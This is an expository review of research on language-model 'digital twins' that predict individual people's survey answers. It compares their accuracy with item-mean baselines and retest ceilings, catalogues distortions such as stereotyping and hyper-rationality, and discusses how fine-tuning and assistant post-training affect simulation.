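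XGBoost needed those answers from about 180 people to match the twins' correlation, and from about 75 to match their accuracy, while the twins had received none. This is an achievement, because a twin can answer a question that nobody has been asked before, whereas XGBoost first needs other people's answers to it. Even with answers from 650 people, XGBoost's correlation stayed below 0.29, so much of what the twins failed to predict was hard for either method to predict from 500 earlier answers. Some of it may be due to people answering inconsistently.

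The interview study supports the same conclusion more strongly. Its combined twins matched 72.8% of GSS answers, while a conventional model trained on about 840 other people's answers to each question matched 72.6%. Fine-tuning an open model, Qwen3.5-27B, on other participants' data and answers raised the figure to 75.2%. The same training with demographics alone reached 62.2%, so detailed information about the individual greatly improved predictions even when the model had learned how people answer these questions.

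### Five distortions, and a retest with a newer model

Peng and colleagues sort the twins' errors into five distortions, which Park and colleagues later looked for in their own twins. The first is insufficient individuation, which means giving answers too close to those the model would give for anyone. In the mega-study, the answers of twins with full data differed by 0.175 of the scale from those of a model with no personal data, but by 0.252 from those of the people they represented. They differed least, by 0.132, from the answers of twins built from demographics. Peng and colleagues call this resemblance to demographic twins stereotyping, the second distortion. Scimex's *AI 'digital twins' are just 'funhouse mirrors'* describes it as answering like an average woman instead of an individual one.

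These distances somewhat exaggerate the problem, because people's answers contain random variation that no twin could match. Twins can also be closer to their own person than to the demographic prediction. With Claude Opus 5.5, the combined twins' GSS answers matched their own person's 73% of the time, the demographic twins' 69% of the time, and those of a model with no personal data 64% of the time. Twins with only an interview or only survey answers were still slightly closer to the demographic prediction. The improvement over the mega-study could come from the newer model, the richer data or the more familiar questions, since all three changed at once.

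Representation bias, the third distortion, means that twins are more accurate for some groups than for others. The Columbia twins were most accurate for people with more education, higher incomes, moderate politics and moderate religious attendance. On the GSS, the accuracy gap between education groups was 6.9 percentage points for demographic twins and 2.7 for combined twins. The consistency of people's own answers differed by 3.5 points between the same groups, and those the twins predicted worst also changed their answers most. Part of the bias may therefore reflect differences in how stable people's answers are.

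The fourth distortion is ideological bias. Compared with the people they represented, the Columbia twins rated others as fairer and more trustworthy, hiring by algorithm as more acceptable, and targeted advertising as less intrusive. The combined twins in the GSS study showed almost no political lean, but their answers also expressed slightly more trust in people than the participants' answers did.

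Hyper-rationality, the last of the five, means answering with more knowledge and better reasoning than the person has. The Columbia twins gave near-perfect answers to factual questions that many people got wrong, and they chose the rational option more often than people did. They were more likely to show human biases that are famous. For example, people tend to keep a preselected option, and the twins did so strongly in a well-known published experiment but not in an unpublished one. The model had probably learned the published result from its training text. A twin can therefore reproduce a textbook finding about people in general without inferring anything about the person it represents.

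Richer data did not reduce hyper-rationality in the economic games. One measure compared average choices with people's own, and scored how much further they went towards maximising earnings. Demographic twins scored 0.042 and combined twins 0.043, while people's own second round scored 0.013. None of the prompted twins predicted individual choices clearly better than assuming that everyone would choose the sample's average. The fine-tuned model came closer, with an average error of 0.24 of the scale instead of 0.29, but it did so by giving nearly everyone the same answer.

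## How much of a twin's accuracy comes from the average answer

The fine-tuned model that did best on the economic games gave nearly everyone the same answer. A twin can look accurate on surveys in much the same way, by giving everyone the item mean, the average human answer to each question. Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, measured how much of the accuracy of published twins comes from this. They first reviewed 52 empirical papers that used language models in place of people. Only six compared the predictions with each participant's own answers to several questions, and none of the six checked whether predicting the average answer for everyone would have done as well. (One of them was the 2024 version of Park and colleagues' interview study. The latest version does report how well the most common answer does.)

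### The parts of an answer

Suppose the retired nurse, her sister and a neighbour rate their support for three policies from 0 to 10. Each number below is the average of the answers that person would give if asked many times.

| | Vaccine mandate | Free bus travel | Bigger hospital budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse | 3 | 7 | 10 |
| Sister | 8 | 6 | 3 |
| Neighbour | 7 | 2 | 5 |
| Item mean | 6 | 5 | 6 |

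Subtracting the item means leaves the deviations, which are −3, +2 and +4 for the nurse. They average +1, so she tends to support policies slightly more than the others do. Ahn and colleagues call this general tendency the person signal. Subtracting it as well leaves her leaning on each particular question, the person-by-item signal:

| | General tendency | Vaccine mandate | Free bus travel | Bigger hospital budget |
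|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse | +1 | −4 | +1 | +3 |
| Sister | 0 | +2 | +1 | −3 |
| Neighbour | −1 | +2 | −2 | 0 |

People also vary from one day to the next. If the nurse happens to give the mandate a 4 today, her answer has four parts:

$$4 = \underbrace{6}_{\text{item mean}} + \underbrace{1}_{\text{general tendency}} - \underbrace{4}_{\text{leaning on this question}} + \underbrace{1}_{\text{noise}}$$

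Her general tendency doesn't help predict her view of the mandate. Adding it to the item mean gives 7, which is further from her usual answer of 3 than the item mean alone. To get close, a model must infer the −4, which comes from what happened on her ward. In this example, the question-specific leanings matter far more than the general tendencies. Across the nine answers, the squared leanings add up to 48 and the squared tendencies to 6.

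A program that predicts 6, 5 and 6 for all three people misses their usual answers by 2.2 points on average. If accuracy is measured by closeness, as in the Columbia mega-study, the program is 78% accurate, even though it has no information about how the three differ.

### Twins against the item mean

Ahn and colleagues applied this comparison to four public datasets, mostly using predictions that the original researchers had released. For each person, they calculated the item mean from other participants' answers to the same question. To measure how well the twins predicted people's deviations, they subtracted the human item mean from both the answers and the predictions, correlated what remained across all people and questions, and squared the correlation. This gives the share of the variance in people's deviations that the twins can explain.

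| Dataset | Model | Twins' accuracy | Item mean's accuracy | Variance in deviations explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Columbia mega-study | GPT-4.1 | 75.8 | 76.9 | 4.4% |
| Twin-2K-500 | GPT-4.1-mini | 72.7 | 75.6 | 5.3% |
| US election survey, 2016 | GPT-3 | 75.3 | 76.6 | 10.8% |
| 40 social science experiments | Qwen2.5-14B, fine-tuned | 71.4 | 73.3 | 1.8% |

The accuracy measures differ between datasets, so only figures in the same row are comparable. In every row, the item mean was more accurate than the twins. The oldest model explained the most variance, but its test had only four questions. Nearly all its success came from party identification and ideology, and it explained 0.05% of the variance in patriotism.

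These results change how we should interpret earlier ones. Toubia and colleagues reported that their twins were 88% as accurate as people answering the same questions again. When Ahn and colleagues reconstructed that test, the twins reached 89%, while predicting the average answer to each question reached almost 93%.

The comparison isn't entirely fair to the twins, because the item mean is calculated from real people's answers to the question being predicted. A twin is given none of those answers, so it also has to estimate the average. GPT-4.1 does this fairly well, and across 133 questions in the mega-study, the averages of its predictions correlated with people's average answers at 0.77.

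A twin can also predict less accurately than the item mean while still containing information about the person, if its answers vary more than that information justifies. The GPT-4.1 twins' answers varied about 0.63 times as much as people's and correlated with them at about 0.23. By the error formula from the previous section, the twins' error would have been 1.11 even if their average answer to each item had been exactly right, against 1 for the item mean. If their answers had also varied by the best amount for that correlation, the error would have been 0.95. The variance the twins explain is therefore a better measure of what they capture about individuals than whether they are more accurate than the item mean.

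### Giving the predictions to the wrong people

The twins explain little of the variance in the mega-study, but what they do explain depends on matching each twin to the right person. Ahn and colleagues shuffled the twins among the participants in each study 10,000 times, comparing each person's answers with predictions made for someone else. The variance explained fell from 4.44% to at most 0.036%.

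This swap control shows that the twins' success depended at least partly on the personal data. It doesn't show that the twins captured anything beyond a person's demographic group, because the swaps weren't limited to people from the same group. The best evidence on that comes from the twins that received only demographic facts, which explained 2.19% of the variance, about half as much as the twins with full data.

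A question-specific leaning may also be shared by a whole group. If everyone in the nurse's party opposed the mandate and most other people supported it, her −4 would count as a question-specific leaning even though millions of people shared it. In the mega-study, twins given only demographics recovered 3.11 percentage points of this kind of variance, compared with 4.31 for twins given the full data. Much of what the twins recovered may therefore be group opinion on particular questions.

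### The retest ceiling

Low explained variance could mean that people's deviations are mostly noise, which no model could predict. Twin-2K-500 makes it possible to check, because its participants answered some questions twice, typically about four weeks apart. Noise on the first occasion should be unrelated to noise on the second, so if the two sets of deviations are correlated, the correlation must come from what stayed the same:

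$$\text{retest correlation} = \frac{\text{stable variance}}{\text{stable variance} + \text{noise variance}}$$

Across 49 questions the correlation was 0.612. About 61.2% of the variance in deviations was therefore stable, and this is the retest ceiling, the most that any predictor could explain. The twins' 5.3% is about 9% of it. (Four weeks is a short time, and the ceiling would be too high if some people simply remembered their first answers.)

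A statistical model fitted to both sets of answers divided the variance further:

| Part of the deviation | Share of variance | Recovered by the twin | Recovered by the person's earlier answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| General tendency | 6.4% | 32% | 88% |
| Leaning on the particular question | 54.8% | 10% | 58% |
| Noise | 38.8% | – | – |

Most of what is stable in people's answers is specific to the question. This part is about 8.5 times as large as the rest, and the twins mostly miss it. The earlier answers recover only 58% of it because they also contain noise. The question-specific part of an earlier answer is 54.8 parts stable leaning to about 37.5 parts noise, so it should recover roughly 54.8/(54.8 + 37.5), or 59%.

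People's own earlier answers are too high a standard for a twin, because a twin is meant to answer questions the person has never been asked. Those earlier answers show that most of the difference between a person and the average answer is real and lasting, but not that anyone could infer it from the person's other answers.

The mega-study asked each question only once, so its ceiling is less certain. The full-data twins recovered 9.0% of the question-specific part if 61.2% of the mega-study's deviations are also stable, but about 26% if only 30% are. The mega-study's questions came from experiments, where answers may be less stable, so its twins could be doing better than the headline figure suggests.

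### Richer data, newer models and fine-tuning

More personal data did make the mega-study's twins more accurate. GPT-4.1 explained 0.10% of the variance in deviations with no personal data, 2.19% with demographics, 2.50% with a psychological summary and 4.44% with the full data. The summary did no better than demographics on question-specific leanings. A description of someone's general character may be of little help in predicting their view of a particular policy or product.

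*When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) tested six models on differences between political parties and found that a fuller description of the respondents helped some models and hurt others.

Changing the model helped as little here as it had with the mega-study's correlations. With full data and default settings, GPT-4.1 explained 3.05% of the variance, and the other models ranged from 2.19% (GPT-5) to 3.44% (DeepSeek). Asking GPT-4.1 to reason step by step raised its figure to 3.86%, and removing the randomness from its answers raised it to 4.44%.

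*When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?* (Jia, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) found similarly modest gains from personal data with somewhat newer models. The study used a Dutch household panel and tested predictions against answers the same people gave later. GPT-5.4 matched 47.8% of a person's answers with no personal data, 50.7% with 34 background facts, and 53.1% when it also had a summary of the person's earlier answers and the earlier answers most relevant to each question. The best result for any model was 53.6%, from Gemini 3 Flash.

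Fine-tuning made the twins worse at predicting individuals. Peng and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on participants' earlier answers. This brought the spread of its predictions closer to that of people's answers, from 0.63 times as large to 0.93 times, but its recovery of question-specific leanings fell from 4.31 percentage points to 1.71. The typical gap between its average prediction and people's average answer also grew, from 8.6 points to 20.3 on a 100-point scale. A fine-tuned model from Toubia and colleagues lost even more of the individual signal, which fell from 5.67 points to 0.52.

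The invented table shows how variety can increase while accuracy about individuals falls. If a model assigned the nurse's answers to her sister, the sister's to the neighbour and the neighbour's to the nurse, the averages and the spread would be exactly right, but the model would be wrong about all three people.

This result doesn't show that fine-tuning always has this effect. Peng and colleagues noted that their fine-tuned model followed instructions less well, so the training may have damaged it in other ways. In the interview study, the fine-tuned model beat the best prompted twins on the GSS, but it had been trained on other participants' answers to the same survey. The mega-study's model had not been trained on anyone's answers to the new questions.

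The full set of 210 social science experiments, which includes the table's 40, also suggests that this matters. One version of the fine-tuned Qwen model explained 7.57% of the variance in deviations in the studies used to train it, but only 0.73% in the 40 it was not trained on. An untuned GPT-4o-mini explained 1.77% in the same 40. Researchers can also try other forms of fine-tuning. In *Aplaud*, for example, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) train a small set of additional weights for each respondent instead of one model for everybody.

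### Missing information or failure to use it

Twins may miss these leanings because the personal data lacks the relevant information or because the model fails to use it. A better model would help only with the second problem.

To see how much information the data held, Ahn and colleagues used ridge regression, which makes predictions from a weighted sum of a person's earlier answers and keeps the weights small to avoid fitting noise. For each question, they chose the weights using four fifths of the participants and tested the formula on the rest. It explained 9.00% of the variance in deviations in the mega-study and 15.35% in Twin-2K-500, two to three times as much as the language models did.

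For Twin-2K-500, this gives a rough budget for the variance in people's deviations:

| Part of the variance | Share |
|---|---|
| Explained by the twin | 5.3% |
| Explained only by the regression | 10.1% |
| Stable, but explained by neither | 45.9% |
| Noise | 38.8% |

The budget assumes that the regression captures everything the twin does, which may not be quite true. The data could explain at least 10 points that the twin didn't. The 46 points that neither method explained could depend on information missing from the data, or on combinations of answers that a weighted sum can't represent.

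Even the 10 points aren't clear evidence that the model read the data badly. The regression learned from hundreds of other people which earlier answers mattered for each question, while the twin had to estimate this without their data. The twin may have taken in everything about the nurse but lacked information about people in general, such as how strongly a taste for saving money predicts answers to a probability puzzle. Interviewing the nurse for longer wouldn't supply that information.

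*When Persona Attributes Improve Population Alignment in Large Language Models* (Fröhling, Rupprecht and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of choosing the five facts about a respondent that would be most useful for predicting an answer. Choosing the facts that correlated most strongly with the answer in existing survey data worked better than letting the language model choose. Larger models chose more consistently, but their choices still worked less well than those based on correlations.

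Twins do much better on some kinds of question than others. In Twin-2K-500, participants said how much they supported ten policies and estimated how much of the public supported each one. The figures below are percentage points of the variance in deviations on those questions.

| Questions | Stable question-specific leaning | Recovered by the twin | Recovered by the person's earlier answer |
|---|---|---|---|
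| Own support for ten policies | 55.7 | 13.4 | 38.8 |
| Estimates of public support | 33.9 | 1.5 | 15.8 |
| The other 29 questions | 49.7 | 0.4 | 25.6 |

The twin recovered about a quarter of people's leanings on policies but less than a hundredth of their leanings on the other 29 questions, where people were almost as consistent. This gap could be due to what the personal data contain or to what the model learned in training. The earlier surveys recorded people's politics, and a language model's training text contains plenty of evidence about which political opinions go together. Most of the other 29 questions came from experiments on judgement and decisions. The personal data may contain little that is relevant to those questions, and the model may have learned little about them. Ahn and colleagues conclude that the contrast isn't enough to determine which explanation is right.

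A more direct test is to give a model the same information in a better form. Deng, Ye and Candogan (2026) did this in *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins* for decisions about whether to buy a product at a given price. A language model proposed traits that might matter and looked for evidence of them in people's earlier answers. The researchers kept only the two traits that improved predictions for 20 people and 20 products, which were restraint in spending and a taste for unusual brands. Together, these traits relied on seven survey answers.

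They then tested GPT-5.4-nano on 30 new people and 20 new products. With each person's complete survey transcript, it predicted 57.3% of decisions correctly. With just the seven answers and instructions for applying them, it predicted 62.3%, so it had evidently failed to make good use of information already in the transcript. The gain was slightly larger when the researchers checked the predictions against decisions the same people made on a second occasion. People repeated their decisions 85% of the time.

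Another of their results makes the improvement less impressive. They trained two decision trees, which are simple sets of yes-or-no rules, on the decisions of the first 20 people. One tree used the seven answers and features of the product, and correctly predicted 65.8% of the decisions from the second occasion. Its accuracy stayed the same when the researchers gave it other people's seven answers, so it had been predicting from the product alone. The other tree used scores for the two traits and reached 68.5%, about three percentage points higher than the 65.2% it reached with the wrong people's scores. The improved language model got 62.6% of those decisions right, which is lower than either tree with the wrong people's data. The researchers didn't test the language model with other people's data, so some of its gain may come from the shared instructions rather than the personal answers.

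The same approach did not detectably help on questions about cognitive biases, whichever of nine proposed traits the model received. The necessary information may have been missing, but the test had at most 20 people per trait and could have been too small to detect a slight benefit.

Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, separated learning about a person from acting on that knowledge. They asked four older models, including GPT-4 and Llama 3.1, to fill in a 60-question personality test as a particular Facebook user would. When the models received the user's real scores on the test's five traits, GPT-4 was the best at turning them into fitting answers, especially for extraversion and neuroticism. When the models received the user's posts instead, the posts did not consistently improve the predictions, and users with very high or low scores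 often came out as average. GPT-4 could therefore act on a trait once it had the score, but it is unclear whether the posts revealed too little about the traits or the models failed to recognise them.

These results support both explanations, but for different amounts of the missing signal. Models clearly fail to use some of the information they are given. The larger part of the missing signal is still unexplained, and nobody has shown that the data contained it.

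### Questions on which people disagree

Predicting the average answer works well when most people agree, so personal data should help most when people disagree. Fröhling and colleagues tested this on six Qwen and Llama models, using four large surveys from the United States and Germany. For questions with unordered options, they measured disagreement by entropy, which for a yes-or-no question is 1 when people are evenly split and about 0.47 when 90% say yes. They compared the questions with the most and the least disagreement.

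With personal data, the models' predictions were closer to the human answers on the questions that divided people most. Without it, the models did better on questions where most people agreed. Fröhling and colleagues suggest that a model's default answer tends to be the majority's, so the model needs personal details to depart from it on a divisive question, but those details can only mislead it when nearly everyone agrees. If they are right, averaging results over all questions, as most evaluations do, hides where personal data is most useful.

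This supports the use of personal data, but it doesn't contradict the item-mean result, because Fröhling and colleagues compared the overall distribution of answers rather than each person's. If 50% of people support a mandate, a model that predicts "support" for a random half of the whole group gets a perfect score on their measure, although it is wrong about roughly half the individuals.

Jia and colleagues compared individuals and found that exact matches were least common on the questions with the most disagreement and for people with unusual answers. Personal data could still be more useful in those cases. If 90% of people say yes, predicting "yes" for everyone is right 90% of the time, and personal data can add at most 10 percentage points. On an evenly split question, the same strategy is right half the time, so personal data can add up to 50 points, although predictions are also more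 likely to be wrong. To show that personal data helps predict individuals' answers to divisive questions, researchers would need to report the improvement over predicting the most common answer at each level of disagreement.

The results for the GSS twins come closest to rebutting the criticism. Park and colleagues' best prompted twins did clearly better than the most common answer, whereas the twins in Ahn and colleagues' four datasets did worse than the item mean. This may be partly because many GSS questions concern politics and social attitudes, and the Twin-2K-500 twins also did best on policy questions. Nobody has yet separated these newer twins' predictions into general tendencies and question-specific leanings.

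Twins also do well when they have a person's answers to very similar questions. In *Personalized Prediction of Perceived Message Effectiveness* (2026), twins given a person's ratings of earlier messages predicted that person's ratings of other messages better than both conventional machine learning and language models without a personal history. This fits the finding that most of what is stable about people is specific to the question, since a person's rating of one message is likely to carry over to a similar one. If the nurse has already said what she thinks of a flu vaccine mandate, a twin needs to infer very little about her to predict her view of a Covid vaccine mandate.

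## Whether an imitation keeps the structure of a person's thinking

To predict that the retired nurse would be suspicious of the free hospital equipment, a twin needs the structure of her thinking as well as her answers to similar questions. That structure is how her beliefs, traits and decision-making habits depend on one another.

Researchers can look for this structure by checking whether a twin's answers relate to one another as people's answers do, whether the twin produces them through a similar process, and whether it still behaves like the person it imitates when the situation changes. A twin can pass one of these checks and fail the others.

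Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, borrow two terms from the psychologist Susan Embretson. Construct representation concerns the process that produces an answer, while nomothetic span concerns how test scores correlate with other measures. Suppose a nurse refuses a booster injection because she distrusts the manufacturer, and her neighbour refuses it because he is afraid of needles. If the manufacturer then offers the same vaccine as a nasal spray, he will probably accept it and she won't. A model that had learned only that both refuse boosters would predict one of their responses incorrectly.

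Correlations are also limited as evidence about individuals because they describe populations. If people who distrust drug manufacturers tend to oppose vaccine mandates, a model can learn this from general text and apply it to anyone who mentions such distrust. It would then be right about the nurse only because she is typical in this respect, and it could still miss links in her thinking that few people share.

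### From personality scores to life stories

*Stories of Your Life as Others* (Wigler, Tsfasman and Matej Hrkalovic, 2026) reports the most striking result in favour of twins. Its 290 participants had taken a 60-question test of six personality traits and shorter questionnaires on subjects such as trust and social anxiety. Claude Opus 4.6 turned each person's results, some biographical facts and a note on appearance into a description of about 1,000 words. GPT-4.1 then played that person in a 24-part interview about their life. Claude Sonnet 4.6 read only the interview and filled in the personality test with the answers it predicted the person would give.

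The resulting scores correlated with the participants' real scores at 0.750, averaged over the six traits. When people take a longer version of the test twice, about two weeks apart, the typical correlation is 0.887, so Wigler and colleagues describe their result as 85% of the human ceiling. Other combinations of models did almost as well. A search of all 2.3 million words of the interviews found no near-copies of the test's questions, so the interviews didn't simply repeat the test. Two other models tried to match each interview to one of five personality descriptions that contained no biographical details. Both chose correctly about 79% of the time, compared with 20% by chance.

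However, the first model had received all 60 of the person's answers, so the experiment measures how much of a supplied profile survives two rewritings. The retest figure isn't really a ceiling, because the last model had to recover the same answers the first had received. Perfect recovery would score 1 however much people's answers change in two weeks. Sonnet scored 0.882 when it read the 1,000-word descriptions directly, and turning the descriptions into life stories lowered the score by another 0.132.

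To turn the scores into an interview, a model needs some knowledge of how traits generally show themselves, such as how a disagreeable person describes a quarrel or what an anxious one remembers about school. It applies this general knowledge to scores that someone else has supplied.

Wigler and colleagues also compared the stories with recordings of 248 of the participants in three-minute conversations. Three models rated both for ten features, including warmth, vulnerability and humour. Nine of the ten correlated significantly, but the average correlation was 0.184, so a feature's rating in the stories explained only about 3% of the variation in its rating in the conversations. The true link may be stronger, because the conversations were short and the models' ratings of them agreed only moderately. The stories of people with high scores for emotionality swung more between happy and unhappy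 episodes, and these people's moods also varied more from one real conversation to another. The stories were realistic in this respect, but emotional people have this pattern in common.

### From twenty answers to nine other questionnaires

*From Five Dimensions to Many* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) required models to infer new information about people, whereas the life-story experiment mainly required them to preserve information they already had. The researchers gave seven models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, the answers of 816 Chinese participants to a 20-question personality test. The models then had to fill in nine other questionnaires for each participant, on subjects such as stress, resilience and intolerance of uncertainty.

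Liu and colleagues calculated how strongly the scales correlated with one another among the participants and in the models' predictions. The two patterns were very similar, with an R² of 0.92 for Gemini. A simpler program that relied on similar wording between questions reached only 0.52, so the models were using more than shared vocabulary.

Every model also exaggerated the pattern. Correlations among the nine predicted questionnaires were about 1.41 times as strong in Gemini's answers as in people's. Liu and colleagues suggest that people's careless or inconsistent answers weaken the correlations, while the models filter out this noise. As evidence, they report that the models' answers were more internally consistent than people's (0.87 against 0.75 on a standard scale), and that the human correlations became 8% stronger when participants who had rushed were excluded.

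Noise probably explains only part of the exaggeration. If consistency were the only difference, the models' correlations should be about 1.16 (0.87/0.75) times as strong as people's. The rest could come from the models having too little information about each person. Suppose that worry about health and dislike of uncertainty each correlate with neuroticism at 0.5 and have nothing else in common. Among people, they will correlate with each other at 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25. A model that has only a neuroticism score must predict both from it, so its two predictions will correlate at 1. It cannot represent someone who worries constantly about her health but is happy to travel without a plan. Twenty answers contain more information than one score, so the effect would be milder with them.

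The models' written reasoning fits this explanation. They typically condensed the 20 answers into a short portrait, such as a sensitive and rather pessimistic person who is prone to worry, and then answered from the portrait. The portrait alone worked nearly as well as the original answers. Liu and colleagues had other models note which of the 20 answers this reasoning relied on. The weight given to each broad trait correlated almost perfectly with the weights in a statistical model trained on the participants' data (0.981), but the weight given to individual questions correlated poorly (0.207). A portrait like this could describe thousands of people because it leaves out much of the detail that would distinguish them.

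A model can also use its general knowledge of which traits go together without information about any particular person. Hommel and Arslan's *Language models accurately infer correlations between psychological items and scales from text* shows that the wording of questionnaire items is enough to estimate how answers to them will correlate. Liu and colleagues' findings are therefore good evidence that models have this general knowledge, but much weaker evidence that they can work out how one person's traits fit together.

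### Beliefs that fit together too neatly

People's opinions are also correlated, though less strongly than their politics might suggest. *Can Large Language Models Predict Associations Among Human Attitudes?* (2025) gives the example of conservatism, which is associated with opposition to legal abortion but also with scepticism about modern art. Political scientists call the strength of these correlations "constraint".

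Barrie and Cerina (2026), in *Synthetic personas distort the structure of human belief systems*, had 28 models answer 52 attitude questions as people with particular demographic traits, and compared the results with the 2024 General Social Survey. They measured constraint, or how well one opinion predicts the rest, partly by using principal component analysis to find the single dimension along which people's answers differ most. The more of the total variation lies along that dimension, the greater the constraint. By this measure, the models' personas had much more constraint than real Americans. They also lacked secondary structure, the smaller patterns that cut across the main division. For example, such personas tend to leave out people like a left-wing voter who opposes a vaccine mandate because of a drug company's past behaviour.

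In *Answering the persona, not the person*, Suchecki and Florès (2026) created 14,000 synthetic respondents, each with the country, personal values and other attributes of one participant in the European Social Survey. They had Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini answer 15 attitude questions as each respondent, and also estimated the typical answer for a person with each profile.

| Correlation | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5-mini |
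|---|---|---|
| Model's answer with the profile's typical answer | 0.59 | 0.55 |
| Model's answer with the real person's answer | 0.28 | 0.26 |

Real people's answers correlated with the typical answers at 0.44. If the models' answers resembled people's only because both resembled the typical answers, the figures in the bottom row should be about 0.26 for Gemini (0.59 × 0.44) and 0.24 for GPT-5-mini (0.55 × 0.44). The actual figures are barely higher. This is unsurprising, because the models had received only the profiles, but it explains how synthetic respondents can reproduce differences between groups while revealing little about the individuals in them.

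The synthetic answers also varied along fewer dimensions than people's answers. Suchecki and Florès estimated the effective number of dimensions in each set of answers, which for 15 questions can range from 1, if one dimension explains all the answers, to 15, if answers to different questions are unrelated. The estimate was 9.67 for people, 5.03 for Gemini and 5.31 for GPT-5-mini. Asking the same question repeatedly did not restore the missing variety, because the variation between repeated answers was only 12% of the variation among people that their profiles did not explain. The models seemed to rely on whichever profile attribute was closest in meaning to the question. When the researchers withheld the most influential attribute, the next most influential one took its place for 13 of the 15 questions.

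*Consequential Behaviour and Representational Fairness in the Validation of Synthetic Research* (2026) recommends treating a structure cleaner than that of human data as a failure. Such neatness is easy to mistake for insight. The paper also warns that a model can reproduce a real correlation for the wrong reason, for example by repeating stereotypes from outsiders' writing about a group.

Much of the excess comes from thin descriptions of the person. When Park and colleagues gave Claude Opus 5.5 interviews and survey answers instead of demographics, its twins closed 60% of the gap with people in how strongly their opinions correlated, and 64% of the gap in how much of the variation lay along the main dimension. Some of the distortion remained even with a two-hour interview.

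### The process behind an answer

Even a realistic set of correlations would not show that a twin reaches its answers the way the person it imitates does. Experiments on biased reasoning can help test this, because people's predictable mistakes reveal something about how they think. Zhang and Ma ran twins from the Twin-2K-500 panel through 16 such experiments and compared them with the human participants. The six models they tested reproduced between 5 and 11 of the human effects.

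Some of the failures suggest that the models reach their answers differently from people. People who have just seen a high number tend to give a higher estimate of how many countries there are in Africa. The twins usually retrieved the correct answer, 54, and Qwen 2.5 Max did so in 99.95% of cases. In another experiment, about 45% of people typically refuse a vaccine, because harm caused by acting seems worse to them than harm caused by doing nothing. The five models with reported rates refused it between 0.2% and 9.4% of the time. If a model answers with a fact or a calculation, a description of the nurse is unlikely to affect the answer.

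Personal details also affect a model's answers differently from how they affect a person's opinions. A woman's age affects her opinions through what has happened to her. Zhang and Ma point out that stating in a prompt that someone is 65 may also lead a model to answer as if that person were retired, in poor health or on a certain income, whether or not these apply.

The twins had a related problem with personality tests. Relevant personal data made their trait scores more accurate, but individual questions often contributed more or less to a trait than they did among people. A twin and the person it imitated could therefore have the same openness score for different reasons.

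Chen (2026), in *Telling Is Not Seeing*, found that a model can have accurate knowledge about people but not use it when it answers as one of them. Chen gave 14 models clear photographs and told them that they had poor eyesight. At the most severe level of vision loss, the models still named 84–98% of the objects, while people who saw correspondingly blurred photographs could only guess. Yet three leading models could predict 80–98% of the human loss of accuracy across all levels of blur.

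This is an extreme case, because a description can't remove detail from a photograph. Chen's reading test is closer to reasoning about a person. The models were given 56 personas, each with a real reader's diagnosis, contrast sensitivity and letter-chart result, and had to copy sentences of various stated print sizes as that reader would. Some people read much worse than their letter-chart results suggest. For example, a person with disease at the centre of the retina may be able to identify single letters but not read sentences of the same size.

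Gemini 3.8 Flash stopped within one chart line of the letter-chart result for 50 of the 56 readers. None of the models could reliably predict which readers would do better or worse than their results implied. A simple regression on the same three facts could, and its predictions had a correlation of 0.38 with how far readers actually departed from their chart results. Unlike the models, the regression was fitted to data from the other readers, but the personas contained the facts it used. The models mostly used the most obvious fact and ignored how it combined with the others.

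### Recognising the person in a new situation

Examples of a person's behaviour can work better than a description. In another of Chen's experiments, viewers chose between two ways of splitting a subtitle into lines. Giving leading models a viewer's age, language and hearing status did not bring their choices closer to that viewer's. When the models were instead given ten of the viewer's choices, they predicted 72–76% of the other twenty correctly, and adding the description didn't help. But a simple predictor given the same ten choices was right 74% of the time. The task also stayed the same throughout, so the models only needed to continue the viewer's habit.

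*Designing Behavioral Profiles for Language Model Simulation of Out-of-Distribution Human Behavior*, from November 2026, changed the rules as well. A language model read records of people playing economic games and scored each player on features such as how sharply they cut their contributions to a shared fund after others had contributed nothing. A second model used these profiles to simulate games with new rules. In the table, 0 means the simulated outcomes were no closer to the human outcomes than an uninformed guess, and 100 means they were as close as another group's would typically be.

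| Game | No profile | Full profile | Best single feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contributing to a shared fund | −1.0 | 62.5 | 65.5 |
| Bargaining between three people | 40.5 | 53.1 | 77.5 |
| Requesting a sum of money | 12.2 | 70.8 | 73.5 |

Behavioural profiles remained useful when the rules changed, but a full profile of up to 30 features did no better than one well-chosen feature. For bargaining, the best feature was a tendency to propose large packages instead of small exchanges. Profiles from one kind of game were less reliable in another, and sometimes led to worse predictions than using no profile.

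These scores compare groups, not individuals. The simulated players had the profiles of people from earlier games, while the human outcomes came from new participants. The experiment therefore shows that some behavioural tendencies help predict how a population will respond to new rules. It did not test whether a person's behaviour in one game predicts that person's behaviour in another. Park and colleagues came closer to such a test. They found that interviews helped predict people's survey answers but not their choices in economic games.

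### Why assistant training can weaken simulation

Some of these failures may come from the training that turns a base model into an assistant. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*. They used Psych-201, a collection of transcripts from hundreds of behavioural experiments, with almost 26 million responses from 208,021 participants. They measured the probability that each model assigned to each response, and compared base models from the Qwen, Llama and Olmo families with versions that had received further training.

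The base model did better in almost every comparison. The average gap was 0.11 standard deviations for models trained to follow instructions and 0.14 for models trained to reason step by step. These gaps are small but growing. For instruction-trained Qwen models, the gap rose from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5, while the base models kept improving.

Binz and colleagues found that assistant models' most likely answer matched people's less often than a base model's did. Answering too consistently to capture the variety in human behaviour therefore can't be the whole explanation. Binz and colleagues suggest that reasoning training replaces human habits and biases with correct answers, which would also help explain why Zhang and Ma's twins were so hard to fool. The Decoder's *Making AI chatbots helpful weakens their ability to simulate human behavior* reports that the average gap was largest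 for experiments on language (0.18), followed by reasoning (0.12), and was only 0.06 for economic games.

Kang and colleagues found a similar loss in conversation. They took seven open models with 7 to 24 billion weights, each in a base and an assistant version, and had them continue real dialogues from Reddit, chatbot logs and conversations between people working on a task together. A model that has learned how people talk should assign real human replies about the same probability as its own. The base models came close to this, but the assistant models assigned high probability to their own replies and much lower probability to the human ones. Their replies were also less diverse in wording and meaning.

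The mixture formula shows why this might happen. Assistant training rewards a single consistent voice, so the model's estimate of who is speaking depends much less on the text. A sample of the nurse's conversation therefore has less influence on the reply.

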